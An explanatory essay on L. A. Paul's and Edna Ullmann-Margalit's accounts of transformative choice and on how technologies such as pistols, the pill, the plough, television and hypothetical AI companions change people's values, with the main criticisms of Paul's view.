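# Transformative experience and choosing technologies that will change our values

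## What a transformative choice is

A transformative choice has at least one option that leads to a transformative experience, which teaches a person something they could not have known without it and also changes their core values. Having a first child is the standard example. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its present form in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argued that the usual way of making a sensible decision, in which people consult what they care about, fails when the decision will change what they care about.

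Paul wrote about individuals, but whole societies also make choices that change what their members care about. Adopting a new technology can be such a choice, and advanced AI is the most pressing case. People will judge the result by values they do not yet hold. Should their present values settle the matter, or their later ones, or is it a mistake to try to settle it by calculation? The individual case comes first here because philosophers worked out the difficulty for single lives first.

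In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) traces discussion of transformative experiences back to the moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick and credits Paul with joining two kinds of change that earlier writers had mostly treated separately. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher who wrote on the limits of rational choice, described very similar decisions in the 1980s and returned to them in 2006.

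### The vampire and the parent

Paul's 2014 book opens with an offer to become a vampire. In Oxford University Press's *Vampires and life decisions*, the offer comes only once, and one painless bite changes the person permanently. They gain immortal strength and speed and intense new senses, but they must live on blood from humanely farmed animals, avoid sunlight, and sleep in a coffin. All of their friends, who used to have similar interests and views, have already accepted. In Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience*, the friends say that it is the best thing ever, and that one has to become a vampire to know what it is like. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (Paul 2019), Dracula turns up at midnight, wants an answer within moments, and will not ask again.

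The friends now have a vampire's tastes, so it is unclear how much their enthusiasm should count for someone who still has human tastes and finds the idea of drinking blood repulsive.

Paul distinguishes two kinds of change in the story. Epistemic transformation is learning what an experience is like when only having the experience could teach it. Personal transformation is a change in a person's core preferences, aims or sense of who they are. An experience is transformative in the full sense when it causes both.

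In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson to show epistemic transformation on its own. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour from black-and-white books and television. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson used the story to attack the view that everything is physical. Paul sets that dispute aside, since her point requires only that Mary could not have known what seeing red is like before she left.

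Because Mary does not know what red looks like, she cannot tell whether she will find it joyous or terrifying, or how strong the feeling will be. Even if someone assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. So she cannot know how good or bad leaving the room will be for her.

Epistemic transformation can be quite trivial. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that nobody learns the taste of Vegemite, the Australian spread, from even a thorough description. Paul agrees, and adds that tasting it rarely changes anyone personally. A person who has never had a child is also in Mary's position, because on Paul's view babysitting, nephews and the testimony of friends do not come close enough to show them what having a child is like. But for most people, having a child also reorders what they care about. Cardiff University's *Choosing for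 changing selves I* describes how someone who was fairly indifferent to raising a child may come to value it above almost everything else once the child arrives. The same post gives emigration as a second example, because research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that migrants' values shift towards those of the country they move to.

Paul allows that some parents do not change in this way, but she argues that prospective parents cannot find out beforehand whether they will change.

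### The calculation and its two failures

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, gives a rule for choosing among options whose results are uncertain. List the possible outcomes of each option. Give each outcome a value and a probability, multiply the two, and add up the products. For an option *a* with outcomes *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the expected value is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o*ᵢ | *a*) × V(*o*ᵢ)

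where P(*o*ᵢ | *a*) is the probability of the outcome if one takes the option, and V(*o*ᵢ) is how much one values that outcome. The rational choice is the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* works through a bet of $100 on a football team that has a 50% chance of winning, at odds that pay $105. The sum is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5, and not betting is worth 0, so a person who follows the rule bets.

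People don't do this much arithmetic when planning a family, and Paul doesn't ask them to. Rough values and probabilities are enough. In the ordinary, culturally approved way of deciding that she describes, a couple do the same calculation informally. They imagine life with a child and life without one, and choose whichever looks better to them.

The couple cannot complete the sum because they have no value, even an approximate one, to enter for V(*o*). They want to choose by what having a child would be like for them, and they cannot know that. Any number they entered would be baseless. They might guess right, as Mary might guess that red will please her, but Paul replies that a lucky guess does not make it rational to have assigned the number. Choosing childlessness by this procedure has the same problem, because it means comparing childlessness with the same unknown value. Paul therefore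 concludes that a couple who decide this way do not choose rationally, whichever option they take.

Decision theorists have designed rules for choosing without probabilities, but these rules still require the chooser to know how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. The "maximin" rule tells a person to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and "maximax" to pick the option whose best outcome is best. Paul illustrates the problem with a menu. A diner in an unfamiliar Midwestern restaurant can play safe by ordering the steak, because she has eaten good and bad versions of both steak and seafood and knows how much she minds each. If she has never tasted Vegemite, she cannot rank its possible outcomes in this way. Listing them as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" does not help, because she does not know how delicious or how disgusting it would be.

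Paul thinks the couple may not be able to leave out the unknown part and decide on other grounds, such as money or the wish to pass on their genes. The value of what having a child is like might be so high or so low that it would outweigh everything else they had counted. Her argument depends largely on how large that unknown value can be, which her critics dispute.

The sum also fails for a reason unrelated to ignorance. V stands for the chooser's values, and a personally transformative choice changes them. The formula can use the values they have now (V-now) or the values they would have afterwards (V-later), and the two can rank the options in opposite orders. Another post on Oxford University Press's blog gives the example of someone who loves Disney World and can buy a year's pass that becomes valid when they turn 80. If only their present values matter, they should pay a great deal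 for it, even though they have good reason to think they will hardly care about it at 80. The formula doesn't specify which V to use. The buyer would age with or without the pass, but a transformative choice causes the change in values, so it helps determine the standard by which the chooser will later assess it.

Each failure can occur without the other. A person who has never tried Vegemite doesn't know how it tastes, but tasting it won't change their values. Suppose instead that a reliable oracle told the couple exactly how they would feel as parents and what they would then care about. They could evaluate every outcome by both their present and their future values, but they would still have to decide which values to use.

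Paul's argument about the unknown value also depends on three assumptions about deciding, which Villiger separates. The first is that values and degrees of belief are real states of mind that a person consults while deliberating. The second is that these decisions have to take into account what an outcome would be like for the chooser. The third is that the chooser must find this out by imagining the outcome from the inside, because a choice based on other people's reports would not be authentically their own. Someone who drops the first assumption may not see a problem. Economists who work with revealed preferences, for instance, count the decision to have a child as rational so long as the person's preferences satisfy certain formal conditions. The question of whose values to use is harder to avoid, because anyone who wants to advise the couple, or judge afterwards whether they did well,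 has to answer it. Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovering what the new life is like, but few of her critics accept it.

### Big decisions

Paul's argument starts from what the chooser cannot know, while Ullmann-Margalit's starts from how the decision changes the chooser. Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but breaks down for the very small and the very large. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) uses grocery shopping to explain the difference. Planning the week's shopping is a medium decision, because the shopper has fairly stable tastes, a budget and some idea of prices, and can weigh them. Taking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf is a small decision, because the shopper has no reason to prefer any box and just picks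 one. A small decision can still have important consequences, since "small" means only that the reasons balance exactly. A big decision changes the beliefs and desires that the shopper would use to weigh any options, which Ullmann-Margalit called the rationality base.

Ullmann-Margalit described big decisions as "core-affecting" and "irrevocable". Her earlier essay *Opting*, written for a 1984/85 yearbook, says that a person's core consists of their beliefs and values, and that someone who changes both abruptly becomes a different person. She meant a different personality, and did not claim that the old person literally ceased to exist. A decision is irrevocable when going back is impossible or would require too great a sacrifice. She also called such decisions irrevocable because the person who wanted to return to their old life would no longer be the person who had lived it. One can wish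 to be one's former self, she wrote, much as one can wish to be a Rothschild. Paul's definition of transformative experience does not require irrevocability, although becoming a vampire and becoming a parent are both irrevocable.

Ullmann-Margalit argues that even a careful person facing a big decision cannot forecast their new rationality base and allow for it. In her view, people ordinarily revise their beliefs and preferences by rules they already have, so they could work out in advance how a given piece of new evidence should change their other beliefs. A big decision changes how a person forms beliefs and preferences, including what they notice and what they treat as evidence. She compares this to the moment when a picture flips and the background becomes the figure. Her claim is about human psychology, and she supports it only with examples and conceptual argument. If people change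 less abruptly than she supposed, her argument covers fewer cases.

From the outside, a great change in someone's life can look the same whether they chose it or not, and Ullmann-Margalit divides such changes by how the person concerned sees them:

- **Opting** is knowingly taking a big decision. The person believes that there are at least two live alternatives and that the choice will change them for good. Her examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up his throne to marry, and the Zionist pioneers who went to Palestine in the 1920s to become a new kind of Jew. The rejected option stays with the opter, as a yardstick for how life has gone.
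- **Converting** also changes the core, and the person knows it, but feels that there is no choice to make. Converts usually condemn the life they have left. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy, when he went to live among the peasants, was a convert.
- **Drifting** is making a series of decisions without seeing that they add up to a big one. People drift into careers and marriages, and she cites a study that found lawbreakers who had arrived at a life of crime without ever deciding on it.

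The same outward act can fall under any of the headings. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler formally became Christians to remove obstacles to their careers, and she suggests that their conversions may have been ordinary decisions or cases of opting, with no conversion experience. She leaves open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but suggests that people break a big decision into smaller, reversible ones where they can.

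A footnote to the 2006 article neatly illustrates the difficulty about whose values to use. A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want New Person's preferences, but New Person approves of having them. To the question of whether he chose rightly, she replies with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

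### A vote on AI companions

Suppose that a country votes on whether to bring AI companions into the care of old people and into its schools. A companion, for this purpose, is a program that talks with one person over many years and keeps a memory of them. Most voters today think that human beings ought to do this work. After a couple of decades with companions people would think otherwise. They would prize help that is available at any hour, and look back on the understaffed care homes and crowded classrooms of the past as a kind of neglect. How a technology could bring about such a shift is a separate question, and the example simply assumes one. It also assumes that we can score both options, by both sets of values, from 0 to 100:

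| | Staying as it is | Adopting companions |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 60 | 30 |
| Values people would hold after adoption | 20 | 80 |

All four numbers are invented. The common scale is also a large assumption, because it means that a score of 60 stands for the same amount of value in either row. Without it, the table would show only that present values rank staying first and later values rank adopting first. For example, dividing the bottom row by four would change its scores to 5 and 20. People would still prefer companions after adoption, but their preference would be half as strong as the present preference for staying, instead of twice as strong.

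Suppose, for simplicity, that each option is certain to lead to its outcome, so its expected value is just its score. Staying scores higher by people's present values, 60 to 30, while adopting scores higher by their later values, 80 to 20. As in the boring father's case, people will be glad of the country's vote either way, because they will keep their present values if it votes no and acquire the later ones if it votes yes.

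The bottom row of the table gives the voters information that Paul thinks nobody can have in advance. Real voters would have to guess at it, which would be a serious problem in itself. The numbers are given here to isolate the question of whose values should decide. The ballot also makes this a case of opting, because the voters know they are making a big decision. A country might instead drift into companions, one care home and one school at a time, without ever holding a vote.

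Ullmann-Margalit restricted her 1980s essay to big personal decisions. She expressly excluded those that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. The vote falls outside that limit, and it is harder than a single person's choice because it has many choosers, who disagree. The country as a whole may have a score of 60 even though some citizens would score staying at 90 and others at 10. A majority for adoption would also change the lives, and probably the values, of people who voted against it.

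It also involves several generations. The man who became boring lived through his own change, so at least one person had experienced both sides of it. A child whose first teacher is a companion will never have held today's values and will have nothing to compare the later ones with, while many of the oldest voters will die before the later values take hold. Much of the bottom row therefore concerns people who have no vote, some of whom are not yet born.

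The companions will also be able to answer questions about themselves, which Mary's colours and Lewis's Vegemite could not. The friends in the vampire example could describe their new lives, and though they were partial, they had once been human. The companions will answer at length and in whatever manner their makers have trained into them, and some citizens will have been talking with them for months by the time they vote.

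## How technologies change the values of the people who adopt them

The vote on AI companions rested on the assumption that living with a technology can change what people care about. Philosophers of technology use the term "technomoral change" for changes in moral beliefs, norms or values that a technology helps to bring about. There is good evidence that conduct and opinion shift after a technology arrives, but it is harder to show that values have shifted, because people whose values stay fixed also act differently when their circumstances change.

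### Three ways to change one's mind

Suppose that a voter judges the care of old people by two things, human company and prompt help. Each form of care gets a score out of 100 on both counts, and her values are the importance she gives to each:

V(*o*) = *w*₁ × company(*o*) + *w*₂ × help(*o*)

She now cares mostly about company, so its weight, *w*₁, is 0.7 and the weight for help, *w*₂, is 0.3. An understaffed care home scores 80 for company and 20 for help, which gives 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. A home that relies on AI companions scores 10 for company and 90 for help, which gives 34. (All of these numbers are invented.) She votes against AI companions, but ten years later she is in favour of them. At least three different things could explain the change.

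**The same values applied to a new option**

Suppose engineers build a companion that handles night calls and paperwork, so that the nurses have time to talk. A home with this companion scores 70 for company and 90 for help, which gives 76 by the values she has always had.

After years of living with companions, she still values company and help but ranks them differently, giving company an importance of 0.3 and help an importance of 0.7. The original companion home now scores 66 and the understaffed one 38, though neither home has changed.

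She gains a new value when she comes to care about something that didn't matter to her before, such as the bond between a resident and a companion, and the formula then needs a third term.

Someone who saw only her two votes could not tell which of these had happened. If she has only met a new option, her earlier and later values agree, so nobody has to ask which should decide. The same is true if she has learned a new fact, such as how often companions break down, because that changes her probabilities and not her values. The question arises only if she has gained a new ranking or a new value, and even these changes amount to personal transformation only when they change something central to who she is.

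### Six mechanisms

In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) identify six mechanisms by which technology changes morality, grouped into three domains (decisions, relationships and perception). They study changes in what people believe to be good and right and in how people act on those beliefs. They leave open whether moral truth itself ever changes.

Two of the mechanisms affect decisions. Technology changes people's options, usually by adding to them. Mechanical ventilators can keep a body going after the brain has stopped working. This let doctors preserve organs they would once have lost, and they had to ask whether they should. Most ethicists came to agree that they may, preferably with the patient's prior consent. Technology also changes how unpleasant or risky a choice is. Insulting someone in person is uncomfortable and invites retaliation, while an anonymous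 insult online carries little risk, so people break the norm of politeness more freely online.

Technology affects relationships through three mechanisms, one of which is supplying new partners, including artificial ones. Danaher has been optimistic that a relationship with a machine can be as valuable as one with a person, but Sætra thinks love for a robot would be deficient because it would rest on power, convenience and control.

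Technology also changes what people in a relationship expect of each other. On one account, washing machines and similar appliances allowed women to consider careers outside the home, and people then began to expect them to have careers. On a rival account, the machines raised the standard for clean clothes and kept women at home washing more. Danaher and Sætra don't choose between the two, since expectations changed either way. Finally, technology can shift the balance of power in a relationship. American car buyers once knew little about prices at other dealers, and salespeople frequently lied to them. The industrial sociologist Stephen Barley found that salespeople became more honest once buyers could compare prices online and end a negotiation by hanging up the phone.

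The sixth mechanism is that a technology changes how people perceive things, by giving them new information, images or mental models. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives the example of the ultrasound scan, which shows parents a foetus as a separate being and a possible patient. How they interpret the scan depends on what they already believed. It probably strengthens the convictions of someone who thought the foetus deserved protection, and it may lead someone else to think of the foetus as a patient on whom doctors can intervene.

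Danaher and Sætra count all of this as moral change, whether or not anyone's values change. But adding an option or making one easier to choose doesn't by itself alter what people care about. Their example of truth shows how hard it is to tell a change in behaviour from a change in values. They argue that fakes and the volume of material have made the truth harder to find online, and that people may pursue reassurance or tribal loyalty instead. Someone who gives up looking for the truth may still value it as much as before, just as someone who buys fewer apples when the price rises hasn't lost their taste for them. But Danaher and Sætra also suggest that people might come to value truth more because it is scarce, which would change how they rank it against other values.

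The mechanisms also combine, and their effects spread. Effective contraception weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage. According to the economist Marina Adshade, some of the people who followed the new norm had children outside marriage, and the stigma around that faded too, which nobody had planned. An artificial companion in a care home could work through all six mechanisms at once. It would be a cheap new option and a new kind of partner, and the firm that ran it would gain power over the residents. Residents might start to find human carers slow, and people might come to see a daughter who visited once a month as attentive rather than neglectful.

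### Changed concepts

Ventilators also changed the concept of death. Some patients on ventilators had a heartbeat but no brain activity, and doctors did not know whether to call them alive or dead. A medical committee considered several answers, including a new definition of death, and eventually proposed the notion of "brain death". Danaher and Sætra mention this change as a result of the new option ventilators created. Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on socially disruptive technologies, treat it as a kind of change that deserves study in its own right. They call it conceptual disruption, a challenge to the meaning of a concept that may lead people to revise it.

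They describe three forms:

- A **gap** opens when no existing concept fits. People feel upset when someone kicks a humanoid robot, as they would for a person, yet they also think that engineers should design the robot responsibly, which is no way to treat a person.
- In an **overlap**, two concepts with conflicting associations both fit. A genetically modified tomato is natural and artificial.
- In a **misalignment**, a concept no longer sits well with people's values. If responsibility requires control, and nobody controls what an autonomous drone attacks, then nobody is responsible when it hits civilians. Most people find that unacceptable, so some philosophers have proposed a new account of control.

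Conceptual disruption doesn't always end in a new concept, since people may have good reasons to keep the old one.

The voter's formula does not easily handle a changed concept. Someone who has always believed that surgeons must not remove vital organs from the living may come to accept that brain death is death, and then approve of operations she would earlier have condemned. She has changed her mind about who counts as living, which is central to her principle. But because the principle's wording is the same, she seems to be applying an old value to a new case. An opinion poll that asked her about the principle before and after would record agreement both times, even though the principle no longer protected brain-dead patients.

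Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel argue in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that earlier accounts do not fully explain why new technologies are so disruptive, and that moral uncertainty is part of the explanation. When a new technology changes people's values, there may be a period in which they do not know what they think. Comparing only their present and later values leaves this period out.

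### Duels, the pill and meat

A mechanism can be plausible without ever having changed a whole society. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022) look for large, group-level changes in morally significant practices in which technology played a noteworthy part. They rely on other scholars' historical work and reject the idea that technology alone determines a society's norms.

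Aristocrats in early modern Europe fought duels to defend their honour, but in Britain the custom had collapsed by the mid-nineteenth century. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that duelling lost its point partly because businessmen and tradesmen took it up. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols made this possible. Unlike most people, noblemen generally owned swords and had learned to fence in their youth, but pistols were easier to get and took much less skill. Duels with early pistols killed fewer men than duels with swords, because the pistols were very inaccurate and duellists adopted many customs to limit bloodshed, so danger doesn't explain the decline.

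On this account, a gentleman could have valued honour exactly as his grandfather did and given up duelling because it no longer secured honour. The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose evidence Hopster and colleagues use, disagrees. He found that the vast majority of London duellists were gentlemen in both 1660–1724 and 1775–1800, although the share of other men grew. In his view, the idea of honour itself changed and came to require gentleness and self-control. If he is right, the pistol mattered less to the decline of duelling than this account suggests.

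When the pill became available in the early 1960s, about 30 million people worldwide used some form of contraceptive technology. By the mid-1990s about 900 million did. The share of Americans who judged sex before marriage "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. Danaher and Sætra report estimates that effective contraception cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%. People who had objected to premarital sex because of that risk could drop the objection without changing any of their values.

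The older morality was about much more than the risk of pregnancy, however. It treated chastity as a virtue and condemned homosexual relations, which carried no such risk. Greater tolerance of those relations looks like a change in values, though Hopster and colleagues see an indirect link to contraception. One argument against homosexuality was that sex is legitimate only where it could produce children, and this became harder to defend once heterosexual couples routinely used contraception. The pill also served values that some people already held. Campaigners had long wanted women to be able to enjoy sex without fear of pregnancy. One of them, Margaret Sanger, founded an organisation in 1921 that later helped to pay for the research behind the pill.

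How technology will change people's values about meat is still unsettled. More than 62% of Americans think animals should have some form of protection or rights, and nearly a third think they should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Antibiotics and vaccines made factory farming possible, and industrial farms keep the animals out of sight, but activists use smartphones and social media to show people what happens inside the farms.

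Hopster and colleagues expect plant-based substitutes and meat grown from cells to make it easier for many people to do what they already believe is right, without changing their values. They also make the stronger suggestion that people who see no alternative to a practice may never ask whether it is wrong, and that a good substitute may prompt them to ask. This second effect is so far a forecast, and confirming it would require evidence about people who had no qualms before the substitute arrived.

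### The plough

Hopster and colleagues' fourth case draws on a 2013 statistical study by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn. In societies that farmed with hoes and digging sticks, men and women generally shared the work fairly evenly. Ploughing takes bursts of strength and is harder to combine with looking after children, so in plough societies men did most of the farming and women did more of the domestic work.

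Alesina and his co-authors used ethnographic records to identify which cultures ploughed before industrialisation, then compared this with the position of women today. Where people traditionally used the plough, norms about women's roles are less equal, and fewer women have paid work, own firms or sit in national parliaments. The pattern holds when the economists control for income per head, religion, family structure, inheritance rules and the intensity of traditional farming, and when they exclude Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Hopster and colleagues describe the effects as relatively small but highly robust.

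The correlation could also arise if societies that already favoured men were quicker to take up the plough. The economists therefore used the land's suitability for ploughing as an instrument, a variable that influences the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. This addresses the problem because a people's views about women cannot alter their soil. The method fails if the soil shaped those views other than through the plough, and no statistical test can completely rule that out.

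Hopster and colleagues explain the persistence by what they call a niche, an environment in which some norms survive better than others. Households produced more food when men ploughed and women worked at home, so they had a practical reason to keep dividing the work this way. Customs then grew up around the division. Plough societies tended to develop dowries, paid by the bride's parents, which reinforced the preference for sons. The first ploughing families may have wanted only enough to eat, as they always had. Their descendants, many of whom have never farmed, may believe that women belong at home and value this for its own sake.

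Even so, the study compares present-day peoples and does not follow any of them through a change. Hopster and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has firm knowledge of how equal these societies were before they adopted the plough. The new value, if it was one, could also have taken hold over generations without transforming any single person.

### Television in Brazil and India

Television spread within living memory and reached some places years before others, so researchers can compare them. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea 2012; draft 2008) uses the expansion of Globo, which had a near-monopoly on Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*. The average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never had a population policy. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under in 115 *novelas* from 1965 to 1999, 72%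 had no children and 21% had only one.

Using census data for 1970 to 1991, the economists compared fertility across 3,475 areas as Globo's signal reached them. They controlled for lasting differences between areas and measured how fertility changed in each one after the signal arrived. The comparison could mislead if Globo went first to places where births were already falling. That is less likely because politicians handed out licences largely as favours, and the economists also tested for it. Fertility did not drop before Globo came, the network's future arrival did not predict current births, and its presence in neighbouring areas had no effect on local births.

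Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) reports published figures showing that a woman's probability of giving birth in a given year was 0.5 percentage points lower where the television network Globo was available. That is 5% of the average, or about the effect of 1.6 extra years of schooling. Globo's signal accounts for only about 7% of the fall in fertility. In the study's 2008 draft, the effect was absent among women under 25 and largest among those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have had their last child sooner rather than their first child later.

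Several findings suggest that the stories themselves mattered, not just the time spent watching television. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was larger for women close in age to that year's main female characters. In areas with the signal, the 20 most popular names for newborns had a 33% probability of including the name of a main character from that year's *novelas*, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. The Inter-American Development Bank, where Chong worked, reported that the share of women who were divorced or separated was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points higher in areas with Globo.

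These findings don't show what the viewers valued, because the Brazilian census does not ask about attitudes. A woman who stopped at two children may have come to care more about independence and less about a large family, which would be a change in how she ranked her values and quite possibly a personal transformation. Or her values may have stayed the same. She may always have wanted her family to get on in life, and have come to believe from the *novelas* that people with few children did so. The economists found larger falls in fertility just after *novelas* about upward social mobility, which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

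In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied attitudes in rural India using surveys that followed the same individuals for three years. According to La Ferrara and colleagues, the surveys covered 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of those villages got cable television during that time. After cable arrived, villagers were less likely to call violence against wives acceptable and less likely to prefer sons. Women reported more autonomy, school enrolment rose and fertility fell.

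Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, re-analysed the survey and could mostly reproduce these results with Jensen and Oster's own data and code. However, they found no effect on women without education. When they built the index of attitudes to violence in a way they thought better grounded in theory, the effect on it shrank, and the effect on women's autonomy weakened too. They also found errors in the school enrolment figures and doubted that the data had enough statistical power to detect effects of this size reliably, which is a concern when only 21 villages changed.

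The change in attitudes to violence is still the closest these studies come to measuring a change in values, because cable television gave husbands and wives no new option that would make a beating more or less acceptable by their old standards. Some women may only have learned from television which answer an educated interviewer would want to hear. But a woman who sincerely stopped believing that her husband was entitled to beat her would have changed her view of what she was owed as a person, and that would be a personal transformation. The weaker preference for sons is more ambiguous, since parents who came to believe that daughters could earn a living might want sons less without any change in what they hoped children would do for them.

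## The view that this is ordinary uncertainty

Several philosophers think that transformative choices are like a farmer's decision to plant. The farmer can't know what next summer's weather will do to his crop, but he can estimate how likely a good summer is and how much he stands to gain or lose, and nobody thinks he needs a special theory of rational choice. Similarly, a woman in rural India could not have known, before cable television reached her village, what she would come to think of her husband's rights. On this view, the stakes in transformative choices are higher and the evidence is worse, but calculating expected value still works. Chang, for instance, argues in *Transformative Choices* (2015) that choices which change people through some later experience raise no difficulty for standard approaches.

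If these philosophers are right, the country voting on AI companions needs better evidence rather than new philosophy. One can agree with them and still reject the claim that AI is a normal technology.

### The mystery box

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that Mary cannot know what red looks like before she leaves her room. They reject Paul's inference that she therefore cannot rationally judge how good seeing red would be for her, because what an experience is like is different from how much someone values it. Mary may prefer sugar to salt, for example, while her prison guard has the opposite preference. People can also know that an experience would be bad without having had it, such as a year without human contact in a high-security prison.

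Their main example is the "Mystery Closet", which later writers call the mystery box. A funfair invites customers to step inside, for free, and have an experience that almost none of them will have had before. Thousands have gone in, and every one of them says they greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to have gone in, and it would be rational for her to go.

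Testimony is rarely unanimous, so Dougherty and colleagues add a simplified case about durian, in which half the people who try the fruit quite like the taste and half find it slightly nauseating. Mary should give each result a probability of 0.5. She can then reasonably eat the durian if she likes taking risks and refuse it if she doesn't.

On their view, Paul's examples owe much of their force to this second kind of ignorance, not knowing which outcome will occur. Someone looking at a grey sky knows what it is like to walk home wet or dry, but not which she will do. Similarly, Paul worries that a new vampire might be disgusted by animal blood and crave human blood. The would-be vampire doesn't know which of two lives he would get, and decision theory is meant to handle that kind of uncertainty.

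Paul's argument would also rule out too much. If Mary could not put a value on experiences she has never had, she could not rationally accept a first date, because it might lead to love or to a child. Almost every decision carries some chance of an experience that is new to the chooser. Paul has narrowed her claim. Dougherty and colleagues report that she accepts testimony as a rational guide in the closet and durian cases, and now concentrates on choices with high stakes, conflicting testimony and a change in core preferences.

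Other critics think that Paul gives too much weight to how an outcome feels. Voters can find out what AI companions cost and how often a night call goes unanswered, and they may care more about these things than about what daily life with a companion feels like. Bykvist and Stefánsson, whose paper Villiger discusses, call a person who cares about almost nothing but how an experience feels a "texture fetishist". Villiger, however, accepts Paul's argument that the unknown value of that feeling could outweigh everything else.

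### Similar experiences and imagination

Mary can learn something about Vegemite without tasting it. If she reads that it is intensely salty and savoury, as soy sauce and anchovies are, and those have always revolted her, she can expect to dislike it. Dougherty and colleagues make the same point about a childless kindergarten teacher, who has some grounds for predicting how he would take to fatherhood because he loves looking after children and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts.

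The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this reply. Elizabeth Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, is some evidence of what parenthood is like. Meena Krishnamurthy thinks that babysitting, and even raising a cat, share elements with it. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that parents are often short of sleep and money, and that graduate students already know how both feel. Amy Kind thinks imagining parenthood differs from imagining an evening's babysitting only in being harder, and that a person with a good imagination can work up from one to the other. Nomy Arpaly has less confidence in the imagination, but she also denies that a lack of experience is the real obstacle. She thinks people fail to foresee things because the details never occur to them, just as few have noticed that a giraffe's coffee would be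 cold by the time it reached the stomach.

In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion with the psychologist Paul Bloom, Paul says that nieces and babysitting don't help because the attachment to their own child transforms a parent, and that attachment partly depends on who the child turns out to be. She answers Harman that someone with close enough experience may know what parenthood is like, but then parenthood will not be epistemically transformative for her. This protects Paul's definition, but it makes the number of people who face her problem depend on how much they have already lived through. Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, sees a difficulty for the other side too, since it has to explain how people still learn something from experiences they could imagine beforehand. She suggests that a person's new perspective and social surroundings may let them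 appreciate what they could already imagine.

The encyclopedia cites work by Zimmerman and Ullman in support of reasoning from similar cases, which they modelled on a computer in 2020. In their example, a man at a market stall finds a yellow fruit shaped like a grape. The model sorts foods into nested categories (food, fruit, grape) and treats shape as a better guide to taste than colour. Given experience of green grapes and green broccoli, it groups the yellow fruit with the grapes and predicts that eating it will be about as pleasant as eating a green one. It can also account for how much a person enjoys or dislikes trying new things.

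The model supports the market-goer's reasoning, but a yellow grape is an easy case. In the Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions*, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger complains that research on decisions often relies on highly simplified tasks. Zimmerman and Ullman say their model would struggle with a choice like exchanging one of the senses for a new one. In an earlier commentary on Paul's book, McCoy and Ullman "largely" granted her central arguments. Anyone who applies the method to AI companions must first decide what a companion resembles, which is in dispute. A voter who compares companions to telephones will make a different prediction from one who compares them to pets or friends.

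Villiger describes a 2022 meta-analysis in which Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformation makes prediction especially hard, though the predictions could be equally poor in both cases.

### Reports from those who went first

Testimony does better than imagination when many people have already had the experience. Suppose that several other countries brought in AI companions ten years ago, and that surveys there support a 0.7 chance that people who adopt companions will come to rate them at 80 and a 0.3 chance that they will rate them at 10. (These numbers are invented, and they replace the earlier assumption that everyone would settle at 80.) The expected value of adopting is

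0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 56 + 3 = 59

Staying scores 60, one point more than adopting, so the country should keep its human carers. If the chance of a rating of 80 were 0.72, adopting would score 60.4 and the country should adopt instead. The voters therefore have good reason to pay for a larger survey before they decide, as they would before building a bridge. They can also use evidence from behaviour. Dougherty and colleagues observe that anyone can see that a dog bounding on a beach is enjoying himself, and that eating less, sleeping less and avoiding company are signs that a person's life is going badly. Carers could look for the same signs in residents who can no longer answer questions.

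Parents' reports are a test case for how far to trust such surveys. A mother may be glad that her child exists, and say that having the child was good for her, even though it made her life worse. Harman, in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), raises this objection against her own view. She replies that it is still generally reasonable to rely on what others say about the value of their lives. A resident who has grown fond of a companion might, like the mother, overrate the years spent with it.

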